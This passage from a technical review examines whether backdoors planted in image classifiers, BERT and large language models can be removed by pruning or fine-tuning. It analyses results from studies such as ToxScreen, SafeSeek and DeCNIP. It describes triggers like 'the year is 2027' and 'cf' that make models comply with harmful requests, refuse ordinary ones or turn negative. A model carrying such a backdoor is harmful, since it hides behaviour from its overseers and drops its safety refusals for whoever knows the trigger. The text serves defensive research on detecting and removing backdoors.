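In these networks, both φ(z) and its slope φ′(z) are zero when z is negative, so the loss gradients for the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero too. If a neuron is dormant on every ordinary example, fine-tuning leaves these weights exactly as the attacker set them. If a backdoor shares its neurons with the task, ordinary examples keep changing the weights it depends on.

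The table uses Liu and colleagues' own results to check this. It gives attack success rates for the original backdoors ("separate") and for backdoors trained to share neurons. Some starting rates differ by one percentage point from those in the pruning experiment.

| Backdoor | No defense | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, separate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared | 100% | 0% | 0% |
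| Speech, separate | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Speech, shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, separate | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Traffic signs, shared | 90% | 42% | 37% |

The traffic-sign results fit the argument well, because fine-tuning barely weakened the separate backdoor but removed more than half of the shared one. The speech results fit only in part. The separate backdoor survived at 44%, as expected if some of its neurons were dormant, but the shared one survived slightly better when it should have survived less well. The face results don't fit at all, because fine-tuning alone completely removed a backdoor that should have survived.

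The sunglasses backdoor must have depended on weights that fine-tuning on ordinary faces could change. Its neurons may have been active on a few ordinary faces, even though their average activation was low. Fine-tuning may also have changed the earlier layers that feed those neurons or the later layers that act on their output. In either case, the backdoor was less isolated than the pruning result suggests, even though pruning removed it with almost no loss of accuracy.

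Fine-pruning combines the two defenses. Pruning removes neurons that only the backdoor uses, and fine-tuning then repairs the ordinary task and changes the weights of any neurons the two behaviors share. Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning alone in all six cases. It never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised accuracy on traffic signs. It has since become a standard baseline for new defenses, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) still uses it.

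However, fine-pruning is a weaker test of a backdoor's location than pruning alone. It cut the shared speech backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%, even though that backdoor had no neurons of its own. When fine-pruning removes a backdoor, the backdoor may have occupied separate neurons, or retraining may have overwritten it.

### Sensitive neurons

Later researchers looked for marks of a backdoor neuron other than inactivity. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tested how networks react when somebody tampers with their neurons. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with a different small δ and ξ for each neuron, and chose these numbers to do as much damage as possible on ordinary images:

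maximize L((1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

Backdoored networks made more errors than an honest one under the same limit ε. In most of those errors, the networks predicted the attacker's target label, although none of the images contained the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to dormant backdoor neurons, which a small increase in the weights or bias can activate on ordinary inputs. Their defense removes neurons chosen to keep the rest of the network accurate even under the worst tampering.

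Wu and Wang tested the defense on ResNet-18, an image network in which they count 4,810 neurons. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and the defender had 500 ordinary images. Over six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 98% to about 1%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Against the attack that blends a faint noise pattern into the whole picture, the defense removed 233 neurons, or about 5%. Because Wu and Wang never retrain the remaining neurons, their results are better evidence for separable parts than any result from fine-pruning.

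Fine-pruning did much worse in the same comparison, leaving an average attack success rate of 21%, and 65% for the blended pattern. Fine-tuning alone left 12% on average, though it reduced accuracy more. This is a second case of retraining weakening backdoors that it should not have been able to affect.

The order of removal mattered here too. Wu and Wang also tried ranking neurons only by how little their removal hurt accuracy, without any tampering. Pruning a little over 5% of the network in that order still removed the backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy, because the ranking mixed useful neurons with backdoor neurons.

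The depth of the pruned layer also mattered. In a small digit-reading network, removing two neurons from the second layer cut the attack success rate to 0.4% and left accuracy at 99%. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer still left an attack success rate of 4.4%, and accuracy fell to 92%. This roughly fits the hypothesis that a detector feeds into neurons that also process ordinary inputs.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, estimated sensitivity from the weights alone, without running the network on any data. A neuron that detects a small sticker has to change its output a lot when the image changes a little. The Lipschitz constant measures this. For a function g, it is the smallest number K such that

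‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The exact constant is hard to compute for a neuron deep in a network, but multiplying together the largest amount by which each layer can stretch its input gives an upper limit. Neurons in the same layer share the factors for all the earlier layers, so a defender can rank them by their own weights. Zheng and colleagues removed the neurons whose value was unusually high for their layer.

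To check that this picks out the right neurons, they defined the trigger-activated change as the average difference in a neuron's output between the same images with and without the trigger. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets-style backdoor, the neurons that the trigger changed most usually also had high sensitivity limits. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't compute this change, but researchers can use it to check other ways of identifying backdoor neurons.

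### Large weights

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed filters one at a time from networks with six kinds of backdoor and measured how much the error rose on ordinary images and on triggered ones. Some filters mattered for only one task, some for neither, and some, which they call hybrid, for both. So the two behaviors can share some filters without an attacker arranging it. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) builds its defense around such shared components.

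Li and colleagues base their method on the assumption that a hybrid filter contains some weights for the backdoor and others for the ordinary task. If so, removing individual weights could separate the backdoor from the ordinary task even if removing whole filters cannot. The filter measurements don't test this assumption.

They also found that among filters equally important to the ordinary task, most backdoor filters had larger weights than the others. Weight decay may explain this, because training on the triggered examples kept the extra weights they relied on from shrinking. But some more advanced attacks leave backdoor filters with small weights, which makes these filters hard to tell from filters that do nothing.

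Engineers commonly compress a network by deleting its smallest weights first. If backdoor weights tend to be large, this should remove them last. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on poisoned data, then repeatedly deleted the smallest fifth of the remaining weights until one network had less than 0.03% left. That network's accuracy on ordinary inputs had fallen to about chance, but its backdoor still worked almost perfectly. Deleting the smallest weights first can therefore destroy the task before the backdoor, the opposite of what happened in Liu and colleagues' original experiments, which removed the least active neurons first.

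Chen and colleagues could reconstruct the trigger from the remaining network, so it was evidently not just giving the attacker's label to every image. A more serious limitation is that they kept training on the poisoned data between deletions, so the network could repeatedly relearn the backdoor using the remaining weights. Their experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can run on very few weights, but not that the original backdoor used only those weights.

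### Where inactivity is a poor guide

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-pruning with newer defenses against six attacks on three image datasets. Fine-pruning's results varied widely by attack and dataset. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of five attacks to below 15% but left a BadNets-style backdoor at 100%. On a dataset of road signs, four of the six attacks still succeeded more than 75% of the time. Across all three datasets, the success rate after fine-pruning was at most 11% for a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image and at least 99% for the BadNets-style one. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that pruning results also vary between kinds of backdoor in language models.

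Some of these failures may come from pruning too few neurons. Iwahana and colleagues always pruned 20%, but in Liu and colleagues' networks the backdoor was unaffected until 68% had been pruned. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* follows the original procedure more closely, pruning up to 95% but stopping before performance drops by more than 2.5%. Pruning only 20% makes Iwahana and colleagues' comparison a weak test of whether backdoor neurons are dormant, although it can't explain why the same setting removed some backdoors and left others untouched.

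In the same comparison, pruning by Zheng and colleagues' sensitivity measure left one CIFAR-10 network with 10% accuracy, which is chance, and an attack success rate of 100%. That success rate is misleading because the network was presumably giving the attacker's label to every input.

Another experiment by Iwahana and colleagues is more troubling for pruning as a test. They estimated each neuron's trigger-activated change without using the trigger, and pruned the neurons with the highest estimates. On the road signs, this cut the BadNets-style backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 0.3%, while accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.5%. Judged by retention, the backdoor was separable and had been removed. But when they fine-tuned the pruned network on ordinary images only, the attack success rate returned to 98.8%.

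The network could hardly have learned the trigger from images that didn't contain it. More likely, other neurons still responded to the trigger, and retraining restored their influence on the output while also restoring performance on the ordinary task. The backdoor did not recover on the third dataset, which has 200 classes of photographs. There, fine-tuning after pruning lowered the average attack success rate from 17% to 0.2%. Even so, when a backdoor stops working right after pruning, some neurons may still respond to the trigger without affecting the output. To check for this, an experimenter should retrain the network on ordinary data and test again.

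How often the trigger appears in training may affect how separate the backdoor becomes. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, varied the share of poisoned training images. When 10% were poisoned, retraining only the final layer cut the success rate of every attack they tried to below 5%. When 1% were poisoned, a BadNets-style attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the same retraining, and 99.8% of the time after retraining the whole network.

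To see why, Min and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of how the network represents images just before its final layer. At 10% poisoning, images with the blended trigger formed a separate cluster, but at 1% they lay among the ordinary images of the attacker's target class. The network had apparently learned to represent a triggered image as an ordinary member of that class, so the final layer could not distinguish the two. Replacing the final layer with random weights and then retraining the earlier layers worked better. Across eight backdoors planted at rates of 1% or less, this lowered the average attack success rate from 90% to 15%, and accuracy from 94.7% to 91.8%.

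These maps show whether images are far apart in the network's representation, not whether different neurons handle them. The poisoning rate also doesn't explain the odd pattern in Liu and colleagues' results. Triggers appeared in about half of the training data for traffic signs, for 14% of the people in the face data, and in 9% of the speech recordings, yet fine-tuning was least effective against the separate backdoor on traffic signs.

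Some kinds of backdoor may inherently share neurons with the network's ordinary functions. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) finds that pruning by activity fails against backdoors planted without changing any labels in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. It attributes this failure to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already uses for ordinary inputs. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) argues that fine-pruning also works poorly when the attacker's label depends on the true label, because the network has to recognize the true class before it can give the attacker's label.

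The speech backdoor is of this second kind, since the network has to recognize a digit before it can answer with the next one up. Pruning still cut the backdoor's success rate from 77% to 13%, with little harm to ordinary digit recognition. This would make sense if a few neurons detect the noise that triggers the backdoor and the rest of the backdoor relies on the neurons that ordinarily recognize digits. Pruning could then disable the backdoor by removing only the neurons that detect the noise.

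## Pruning language models without knowing the trigger

The image classifiers in the pruning experiments each had one task. A language model has many abilities, learned from a huge amount of text, and an attacker typically adds a backdoor afterward with at most a few thousand examples. *ToxScreen* argues that this difference should make the backdoor easier to prune. General abilities should be spread redundantly across the network, while the backdoor should sit in a small circuit because a short, narrow round of fine-tuning produced it.

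*ToxScreen* is a collection of about 800 backdoored language models, ranging from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and mentions of Joe Biden. For most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Other examples contained the same requests without the trigger, followed by normal answers, so that the model would learn to misbehave only when the trigger was present.

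The published pruning results cover two kinds of backdoor. A refusal backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A sentiment backdoor makes it answer ordinary questions in an extremely negative tone. Each model was pruned in five ways, by removing attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. None of these methods uses the trigger. The experimenters removed 10%, 50% or 90% each time, then measured the attack success rate and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

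In *ToxScreen*, removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers cut it to 7%. The models still scored 0.43 to 0.45 on MMLU, about 75% of their original score. The paper concludes that refusal backdoors fade faster than knowledge and probably occupy a sparser circuit. Sentiment backdoors did not follow this pattern. Their success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44.

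A starting rate of 21% is low for a backdoor, and it is an average over very different models. The strongest refusal backdoor in each of the six base models worked on 22% to 82% of triggered requests. The strongest sentiment backdoors worked on 71% to 85% in four of the base models, but on 5% and 8% in the other two. The averages therefore mix working backdoors with some that barely worked, and may not describe any single model well.

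### The same results as retention

A model that keeps 75% of its MMLU score has lost more than a quarter of its above-chance performance, because guessing among four options already scores about 0.25. The table applies the retention formula to *ToxScreen*'s rounded averages at 50% pruning; the resulting figures do not appear in the paper. The calculation uses a floor of 0.25 and an unpruned score of 0.58 for MMLU and, for now, a floor of zero for the backdoors.

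| Backdoor | Half removed | Attack success rate | MMLU after | Backdoor retention | Knowledge retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Attention heads | 21% → 10% | 0.43–0.45 | 48% | 55–61% |
| Refusal | MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 0.43–0.45 | 33% | 55–61% |
| Refusal | Individual weights | 21% → 2% | 0.30 | 10% | 15% |
| Sentiment | Heads or MLP layers | 46% → 26% | 0.44 | 57% | 58% |

On this scale, much of the reported separation disappears. Pruning attention heads damaged the refusal backdoors only slightly more than knowledge, and pruning individual weights removed almost all of both. Pruning MLPs still produced a gap of more than 20 points, but the model lost about 40% of its knowledge and kept a third of the backdoor, which is far from meeting the definition of separable. Sentiment backdoors and knowledge declined together.

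*ToxScreen* gives no separate figures for random pruning, which would have helped to show whether the order of removal mattered.

The baseline for a backdoor should be how often the model shows the behavior without the trigger, but *ToxScreen* reports this rate only for unpruned models with the strongest backdoors. The rate is 1% to 3% for sentiment, which makes little difference, but for refusal it ranges from 0% to 45% and averages about 15%. Subtracting 15 points from the 21% average, which would leave almost no backdoor to prune, would not be valid because the two averages cover different sets of models.

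Pruning can also change the untriggered rate. A damaged model may be unable to write usable instructions for anything, so it would fail to help with a harmful request with or without the trigger. Suppose that 5% of untriggered requests succeeded before pruning. If the rate was still 5% after half the heads were pruned, backdoor retention would be (10 − 5)/(21 − 5), or 31%, well below knowledge retention. If it had dropped to 1%, backdoor retention would be (10 − 1)/(21 − 5), or 56%, about the same as knowledge retention. Without the untriggered rates, we therefore can't tell whether pruning removed more of the backdoor than of the model's knowledge.

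Even the untriggered rate may be too low a baseline for refusal backdoors. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the same models, that simple backdoor training often made models easy to jailbreak, meaning that many unrelated strings also got them to comply. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the planted trigger worked on 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token worked on 53%. Much of the backdoor's apparent success in that model comes from a general weakening of refusal. A stricter test would replace the trigger with a random word and subtract the resulting compliance rate from the triggered rate.

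In another *ToxScreen* experiment, sentiment backdoors instead seemed more separate than refusal backdoors. The experiment planted backdoors while penalizing any change in how the model processed ordinary inputs, compared with a frozen copy of the original. A backdoor that uses separate parts of the network should still work under this penalty. Sentiment backdoors mostly did, working on about 68% of triggered inputs and 3% of untriggered ones across three of the four models. Refusal backdoors worked on only about 9% of triggered inputs, compared with 39% without the penalty. *ToxScreen* suggests that disabling refusal requires a change in the model's representations that the penalty prevents.

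So the backdoor that looked easier to prune was harder to add without disturbing ordinary processing. The penalty settings may partly explain this, since they ruined the fourth model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Only the refusal average includes that model, but excluding it would raise the average to just about 12%.

### Scores from models that no longer work

After 90% pruning, the models scored 0.24 on MMLU, no better than guessing. Yet the measured success rate of the sentiment backdoors was higher than before pruning, at between 61% and 81%. *ToxScreen* takes this to mean that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger as the model degrades.

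The scoring method offers a simpler explanation. A second language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, classified each response as showing strong negative sentiment or not, with no option for incoherent text. A model that has lost 90% of its heads or weights probably produces broken or repetitive text, and the judge may have labeled much of it as strongly negative. *ToxScreen* reports no check on whether the responses were coherent.

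Broken text lowers the refusal score, because the judge checks whether the response carries out the harmful request, and gibberish does not. The same damage could therefore lower the refusal score and raise the sentiment score even if pruning affected both backdoors equally. This may already have happened to some extent at 50%, where the models had lost around 40% of their knowledge.

Pruning might also have made the models more negative in general by damaging whatever keeps their tone neutral. One way to check is to test the pruned models without the trigger. If they sound just as negative, the trigger no longer has any effect. Another is to prune models trained without poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* trained a matched control of this kind for every configuration but pruned only the backdoored models. If a pruned control also scored 61% to 81%, the rise would have nothing to do with a backdoor.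 Iwahana and colleagues' collapsed image network is a simpler case of the same problem.

The measured attack success rate can also fall while the backdoor still works. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a backdoor that makes a model answer every triggered question with one fixed refusal. After 32 attention heads, chosen using the trigger, were removed from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the exact sentence appeared in only 65% of responses. But many of the other responses had just changed "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". When every refusal was counted, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time.

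The post addresses this by sorting responses to both triggered and ordinary inputs into good, strange, wrong and refused. Another language model does the sorting, and the author estimated that it was right about 95% of the time after checking it against 280 hand-labeled responses. Sorting the "negative" responses at 90% pruning in a similar way would show how many were readable.

### Pruning attention heads in BERT

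Researchers don't have to judge free text when they test a classifier, because its output is a label. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often fine-tune for classification, has 144 attention heads. The fine-tuned model bases its label on a special token at the start of the text, which gathers information from the other words.

Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for attention heads that resemble dormant neurons. They planted a backdoor in BERT triggered by rare strings such as "bb". When the trigger was present, the special token gave it more than 90% of its attention in several heads of the last layer. On ordinary text, most of these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the words. They therefore removed the heads with the most even attention first and stopped when accuracy fell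 below 85%. They then applied the same pruning to the original backdoored model and fine-tuned it on clean text.

The test used film reviews and a backdoor that made the model label negative reviews as positive. Fine-tuning alone left the backdoor working on 100% of triggered reviews, while pruning followed by fine-tuning left it working on 46%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the standard deviation over five runs was 26 percentage points, so pruning must have removed much more of the backdoor in some runs than in others. That could happen if a few heads carried most of the backdoor and the ranking identified them in only some runs.

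The same procedure left an attack success rate of 98% when the backdoor had been trained into every layer. Zhao and colleagues also found heads used for both normal and backdoored behavior. One attended mostly to the word "bad" in an ordinary review, but to "bb" when the trigger was present. A search for idle heads will miss a head like this because it is also active on ordinary text.

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune, using the same film reviews but subtler triggers. One trigger was a sentence structure, a subordinate clause followed by a simple main clause. The other was a writing style, such as that of the Bible. They measured the label flip rate, which is the share of negative reviews with the trigger that the model labels positive. All six methods included fine-tuning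 on clean reviews, and accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%.

| Method | Flip rate, sentence structure | Flip rate, style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Prune heads with the smallest error gradients | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| The same, with a penalty on weights | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Prune heads with the most even attention, more in later layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |
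| Prune random heads and combine several pruned models | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Let a reinforcement learning agent choose | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Prune heads with the least uncertain output | 37.4% | 29.5% |

Pruning helped, but hardly more than raising the learning rate, which makes each training step larger and removes no heads. For the sentence-structure trigger, the best pruning method was 1.7 points better, which is less than the variation between runs. For the style trigger, the best method was 0.1 points better. The fine-tuning figures match those that Zhao and colleagues published a year earlier, so Chapagain and colleagues probably did not run fine-tuning alongside their own methods. That would make such small differences even less meaningful.

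Comparing the other methods with the random one shows roughly how much the choice of heads mattered. The best methods beat it by about six points on sentence structure and four on style, but several of the more elaborate methods did no better than random. If the backdoor had its own heads and the ranking could find them, the best methods should have won by much more.

### How much of the remainder is a backdoor

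A flip rate of around 30% suggests that most of the backdoor survived. But rewriting a negative review in an unusual structure or style can confuse a model that has no backdoor, as stickers did with traffic signs. Rewriting sometimes even changes the review's meaning, so that "positive" is the right answer. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, measured this by running the triggered texts through models trained only on clean data. They propose subtracting the clean model's rate:

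attack strength = |success rate of the poisoned model − success rate of the clean model|

Both rates come from the same triggered texts. For triggers of this kind, the clean model's rate is a better floor than the poisoned model's rate on untriggered text, because the rate on untriggered text does not include the effect of the rewriting.

On film reviews, a clean BERT gave the attacker's label to 25.5% of the texts with the sentence-structure trigger. In Chapagain and colleagues' experiment, the backdoored model exceeded that rate by 16.2 points after fine-tuning alone and by 6.2 points after the best pruning method. By this measure, the pruned model kept about 38% of the backdoor that had survived fine-tuning. Without subtracting the clean model's rate, the figure would be 76%. The pruned model kept about 99% of its ordinary performance, taking chance as 50%.

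These figures are only a rough guide, because the floor comes from a different experiment and a floor from one setup doesn't always apply to another. For style triggers, Shen and colleagues found that clean BERT models gave the attacker's label to about 80% of texts or more, over twice the rate that Chapagain and colleagues measured in a backdoored model. Zhao and colleagues also reported a relatively high flip rate for a clean model in their own setup, so some of the remaining 30% is probably ordinary error.

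Training at the higher learning rate keeps about 49% of the backdoor and 99% of the task without removing anything. Keeping 38% and 99% after pruning therefore isn't the evidence of partly separate network capacity that it would normally be. All six pruning methods included retraining, so their results are ambiguous in the same way as fine-pruning's.

The backdoors that survive pruning are more informative. Pruning continued until accuracy started to fall, by which point many of the heads the task could spare were probably gone. Any backdoor that still worked must have used the remaining heads, many of which the task needed, or the MLP layers, which were not pruned. The strongest example is the attack on every layer, which still worked 98% of the time. Ordinary error can't explain that result, because Shen and colleagues' clean BERT gave the attacker's label to only 9% of film reviews with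 a rare-word trigger. However, evenly spread attention on ordinary text is an imperfect sign that a head is idle, so some spare heads may have remained.

Pruning also leaves backdoors partly working in larger models. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, used fine-pruning as a baseline against five backdoors on two classification tasks. Afterward, the backdoors still had success rates of 21% to 39% in BERT and 32% to 58% in Llama-2-7B. In *CROW* (2024), a backdoor with several triggers still worked on 58% of inputs after Llama-2-13B was pruned.

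Jin and colleagues also found a contrast similar to *ToxScreen*'s. Their own defense, which retrains suspicious heads to behave like safe ones, usually worked better against backdoors that make a model refuse than against sentiment backdoors. They suggest that a refusal is a narrow response, while sentiment affects word choice throughout an answer. But another defense in the same comparison did better against the sentiment backdoors in Llama-2-7B. Which type of backdoor looks easier to remove therefore depends partly on the method, so a difference in removal rates is weak evidence that one type occupies a more compact part of the network.

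## Locating the hidden behavior's parts when the trigger is known

An experimenter who knows the trigger can run the same prompt with and without it and look for the parts of the language model that cause the difference in behavior. Some researchers search for a set of neurons whose removal stops the backdoor. Others copy activity from a triggered run into an untriggered one and check whether the backdoor behavior appears. An experimenter who doesn't know the trigger has to guess which parts to remove, and the guesses tried so far have seldom separated a backdoor cleanly from the model's other abilities.

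### Learning which neurons to keep

*SafeSeek* gives every neuron in a backdoored model two on/off switches, called masks. "Neuron" here includes the individual outputs of the weight matrices inside attention as well as the neurons of the MLPs. One set of masks defines a clean network, which should answer normally with or without the trigger. The other defines a backdoor circuit, which should produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights.

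Write c for a neuron's switch in the clean network and b for its switch in the backdoor circuit, each 1 for on and 0 for off. Training minimizes the sum of three quantities:

clean error = distance(clean network on plain input, normal answer) + distance(clean network on triggered input, normal answer)

backdoor error = distance(circuit on triggered input, attacker's output) − distance(circuit on plain input, normal answer)

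penalty = sum over all neurons of [c × b + 0.5 × (1 − c) + 5 × b]

Because of the minus sign, the objective favors a backdoor circuit that fails on ordinary inputs. The first term of the penalty increases with the number of neurons shared by the clean network and the backdoor circuit, the second with the number removed from the clean network, and the third with the total number in the backdoor circuit.

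A switch is either on or off, so gradient descent can't adjust it gradually. Instead, gradient descent adjusts a continuous score for each switch, and the switch is on when its score passes a threshold. The model runs with the switches on or off, but the gradient calculation treats each switch as if it were its score. The search uses 100 examples and takes about half an hour.

*SafeSeek* planted three backdoors in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. The refusal backdoor makes the model refuse ordinary requests that begin with three invented Latin-sounding words, the opposite of what the refusal backdoors in *ToxScreen* do. The jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain "cf". The mislabeling backdoor makes it give the wrong topic for a news item rewritten as poetry.

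The refusal backdoor in Llama is separable by the definition used here. Removing 0.42% of the model's neurons cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on questions from a different dataset. MMLU fell from 68.8 to 67.2, so the model kept 96% of its above-chance score. It also went back to answering triggered questions properly. After the removal, its answers shared about as many words with the reference answers as the original model's did, up from almost none while the backdoor worked.

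The table gives the results for all six backdoored models. The last column is a calculation from *SafeSeek*'s figures.

| Backdoor | Model | Neurons removed | Attack success on new data | Neurons in the backdoor circuit | Circuit neurons still in the clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama | 0.42% | 100% → 0.4% | 1.7% | at least 75% |
| Refusal | Qwen | 0.18% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 6.8% | at least 97% |
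| Jailbreak | Llama | 0.13% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 1.7% | at least 92% |
| Jailbreak | Qwen | 0.13% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 3.2% | at least 96% |
| Mislabeling | Llama | 0.14% | 100% → 30.1% | 8.9% | at least 98% |
| Mislabeling | Qwen | 0.08% | 100% → 6.6% | 1.2% | at least 93% |

The mislabeling backdoor in Llama is the exception, since after pruning it still worked on 30% of poems made from another news source. Some of that is probably ordinary error, because the pruned network mislabeled about 9% of plain articles from that source. But the backdoor worked on only 15% of poems made from the source used in the search, so the search had partly found neurons that matter for one kind of article.

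### Whether the backdoor has its own neurons

Judging by the figures in *SafeSeek*, nearly every neuron in Llama's refusal backdoor circuit also belongs to the clean network, although the paper concludes that backdoor circuits are separate from the parts of the model behind ordinary abilities. The paper reports sparsity, the share of neurons left out, as 98.3% for both the circuit and its overlap with the clean network, so each contains about 1.7% of the model's neurons. The paper takes the overlap's high sparsity to mean that there is hardly any overlap. But a small circuit's overlap with anything else must be small compared with the whole model, so the overlap should be compared with the circuit instead.

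This is easy to miss because the paper uses one name for both the 0.42% of neurons whose removal stops the backdoor and the 1.7% that can reproduce it alone. If these were the same set, the overlap would be empty. The minimum in the table's last column doesn't depend on how the paper defines the overlap. Even if all the removed neurons came from the circuit, 1.7 − 0.42 = 1.28% of the model's neurons, or 75% of the circuit, would still belong to both networks. In the other five models the minimum is above 90%.

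The penalty should have reduced the overlap between the two networks. A neuron in both adds 1 + 5 = 6 units to the penalty, while a neuron in the backdoor circuit alone adds 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. Removing a backdoor neuron from the clean network therefore lowers the penalty by half a unit, but the search mostly left these neurons in. Either the clean network needed them, or half a unit was too small a reduction to make the search remove them.

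Removing a few neurons stops the backdoor, but most of the circuit that can produce it remains and still does ordinary work. This would happen if the removed neurons detected the trigger and activated components that the model also uses for other tasks. However, *SafeSeek* doesn't establish that these neurons detect the trigger. They might instead relay the signal or help produce the attacker's output.

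The backdoor circuit is weaker evidence than the removal. Choosing which neurons to keep is a kind of training, so the search can build a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. This may have happened in the jailbreak experiments. The extracted circuits succeeded on 100% of triggered requests, but the full models they came from succeeded on only 91% (Llama) and 86% (Qwen), so the circuits can't be just copies of what the full models were doing. This problem affects the removal result less, because nearly the whole model is still running and still passes its ordinary tests.

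The result again depended on which units the search could remove. When it could remove only whole attention heads from Llama, it removed 3.6% of them, and the refusal backdoor still worked on 14% of new questions, compared with 0.4% when it could remove single neurons.

### Turning neurons down instead of removing them

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, pick out neurons by their activity. Their method, DeCNIP, first finds a substitute for the trigger, so it doesn't need the real one. It starts with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps in tokens that make the model respond to harmful requests more like it responds to harmless ones. The resulting strings look like fragments of source code, but they produced harmful answers about as often as the real triggers did.

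DeCNIP then compares each MLP neuron's average activity on harmful requests containing the string with its average on requests without it. It selects neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign, and multiplies their weights by 0.1. Across five models and four attacks, changing about 0.1% of the neurons this way cut the average attack success rate from 65% to 3%. The 0.1% figure partly reflects the selection thresholds, which Li and colleagues set separately for each model to keep the number of neurons within a reasonable range.

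They also varied how far they turned down the selected neurons. For a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of programming problems the model solved at the first attempt.

| Strength of selected neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% / 49% | 78% / 81% | 27% / 60% |
| 50% | 15% / 49% | 68% / 80% | 15% / 59% |
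| 25% | 2% / 49% | 42% / 80% | 9% / 59% |
| 10% | 1% / 48% | 5% / 79% | 5% / 57% |
| 1% | 0.3% / 5% | 2% / 1% | 5% / 13% |
| 0% | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.4% / 0.9% | 4% / 2% |

Reducing the selected neurons to a tenth of their normal strength disables the backdoor in Llama and Qwen, and the models still program almost as well as before. Removing the neurons entirely leaves the models hardly able to program. The same neurons therefore serve both the backdoor and programming, but the backdoor needs them at a higher strength. Liu and colleagues had raised this possibility for image networks. An experimenter needs both tests to detect the overlap, because full removal alone would suggest that the backdoor and programming can't be separated, and the 10% setting alone would suggest that the backdoor has neurons to itself.

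A few neurons could also explain the collapse. DeCNIP requires a large absolute change in activity, which favors neurons with large activations, and language models contain some neurons that influence almost every prediction. If the selected set includes a few of these, removing it would ruin the model even if all the others belonged to the backdoor. Testing the selected neurons in smaller groups would show whether this is the cause.

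The selected neurons probably act after the trigger is detected, at a point where different strings have the same effect on whether the model refuses. Li and colleagues selected them with the substitute strings, yet turning them down also cut the real triggers' average success rate to 2.5%. A neuron that recognizes the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" would be unlikely to respond to scraps of code. The neurons may also not be specific to the backdoor, since Hughes and colleagues found that backdoor training often makes a model easier to jailbreak with unrelated strings. Running DeCNIP on models without a backdoor would show how many of the same neurons it picks.

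### Ordinary behaviors are sparse too

Behavior that developers train deliberately and openly can be as sparse as a backdoor, so the small percentages in these papers don't show that backdoors are unusually compact. *SafeSeek* runs the same search on the model's normal refusal of harmful requests. Removing 0.32% of Llama's neurons, fewer than the search removed to stop the refusal backdoor, raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 1% to 96%. It also harmed other abilities more, leaving about 88% of above-chance MMLU performance, so refusal was less cleanly separable than the backdoor.

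Grammar can be sparser still. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". Their score is how much the model prefers the right form of the verb to the wrong one. To test a proposed circuit, they fix every MLP neuron outside it at its average activity and calculate

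faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

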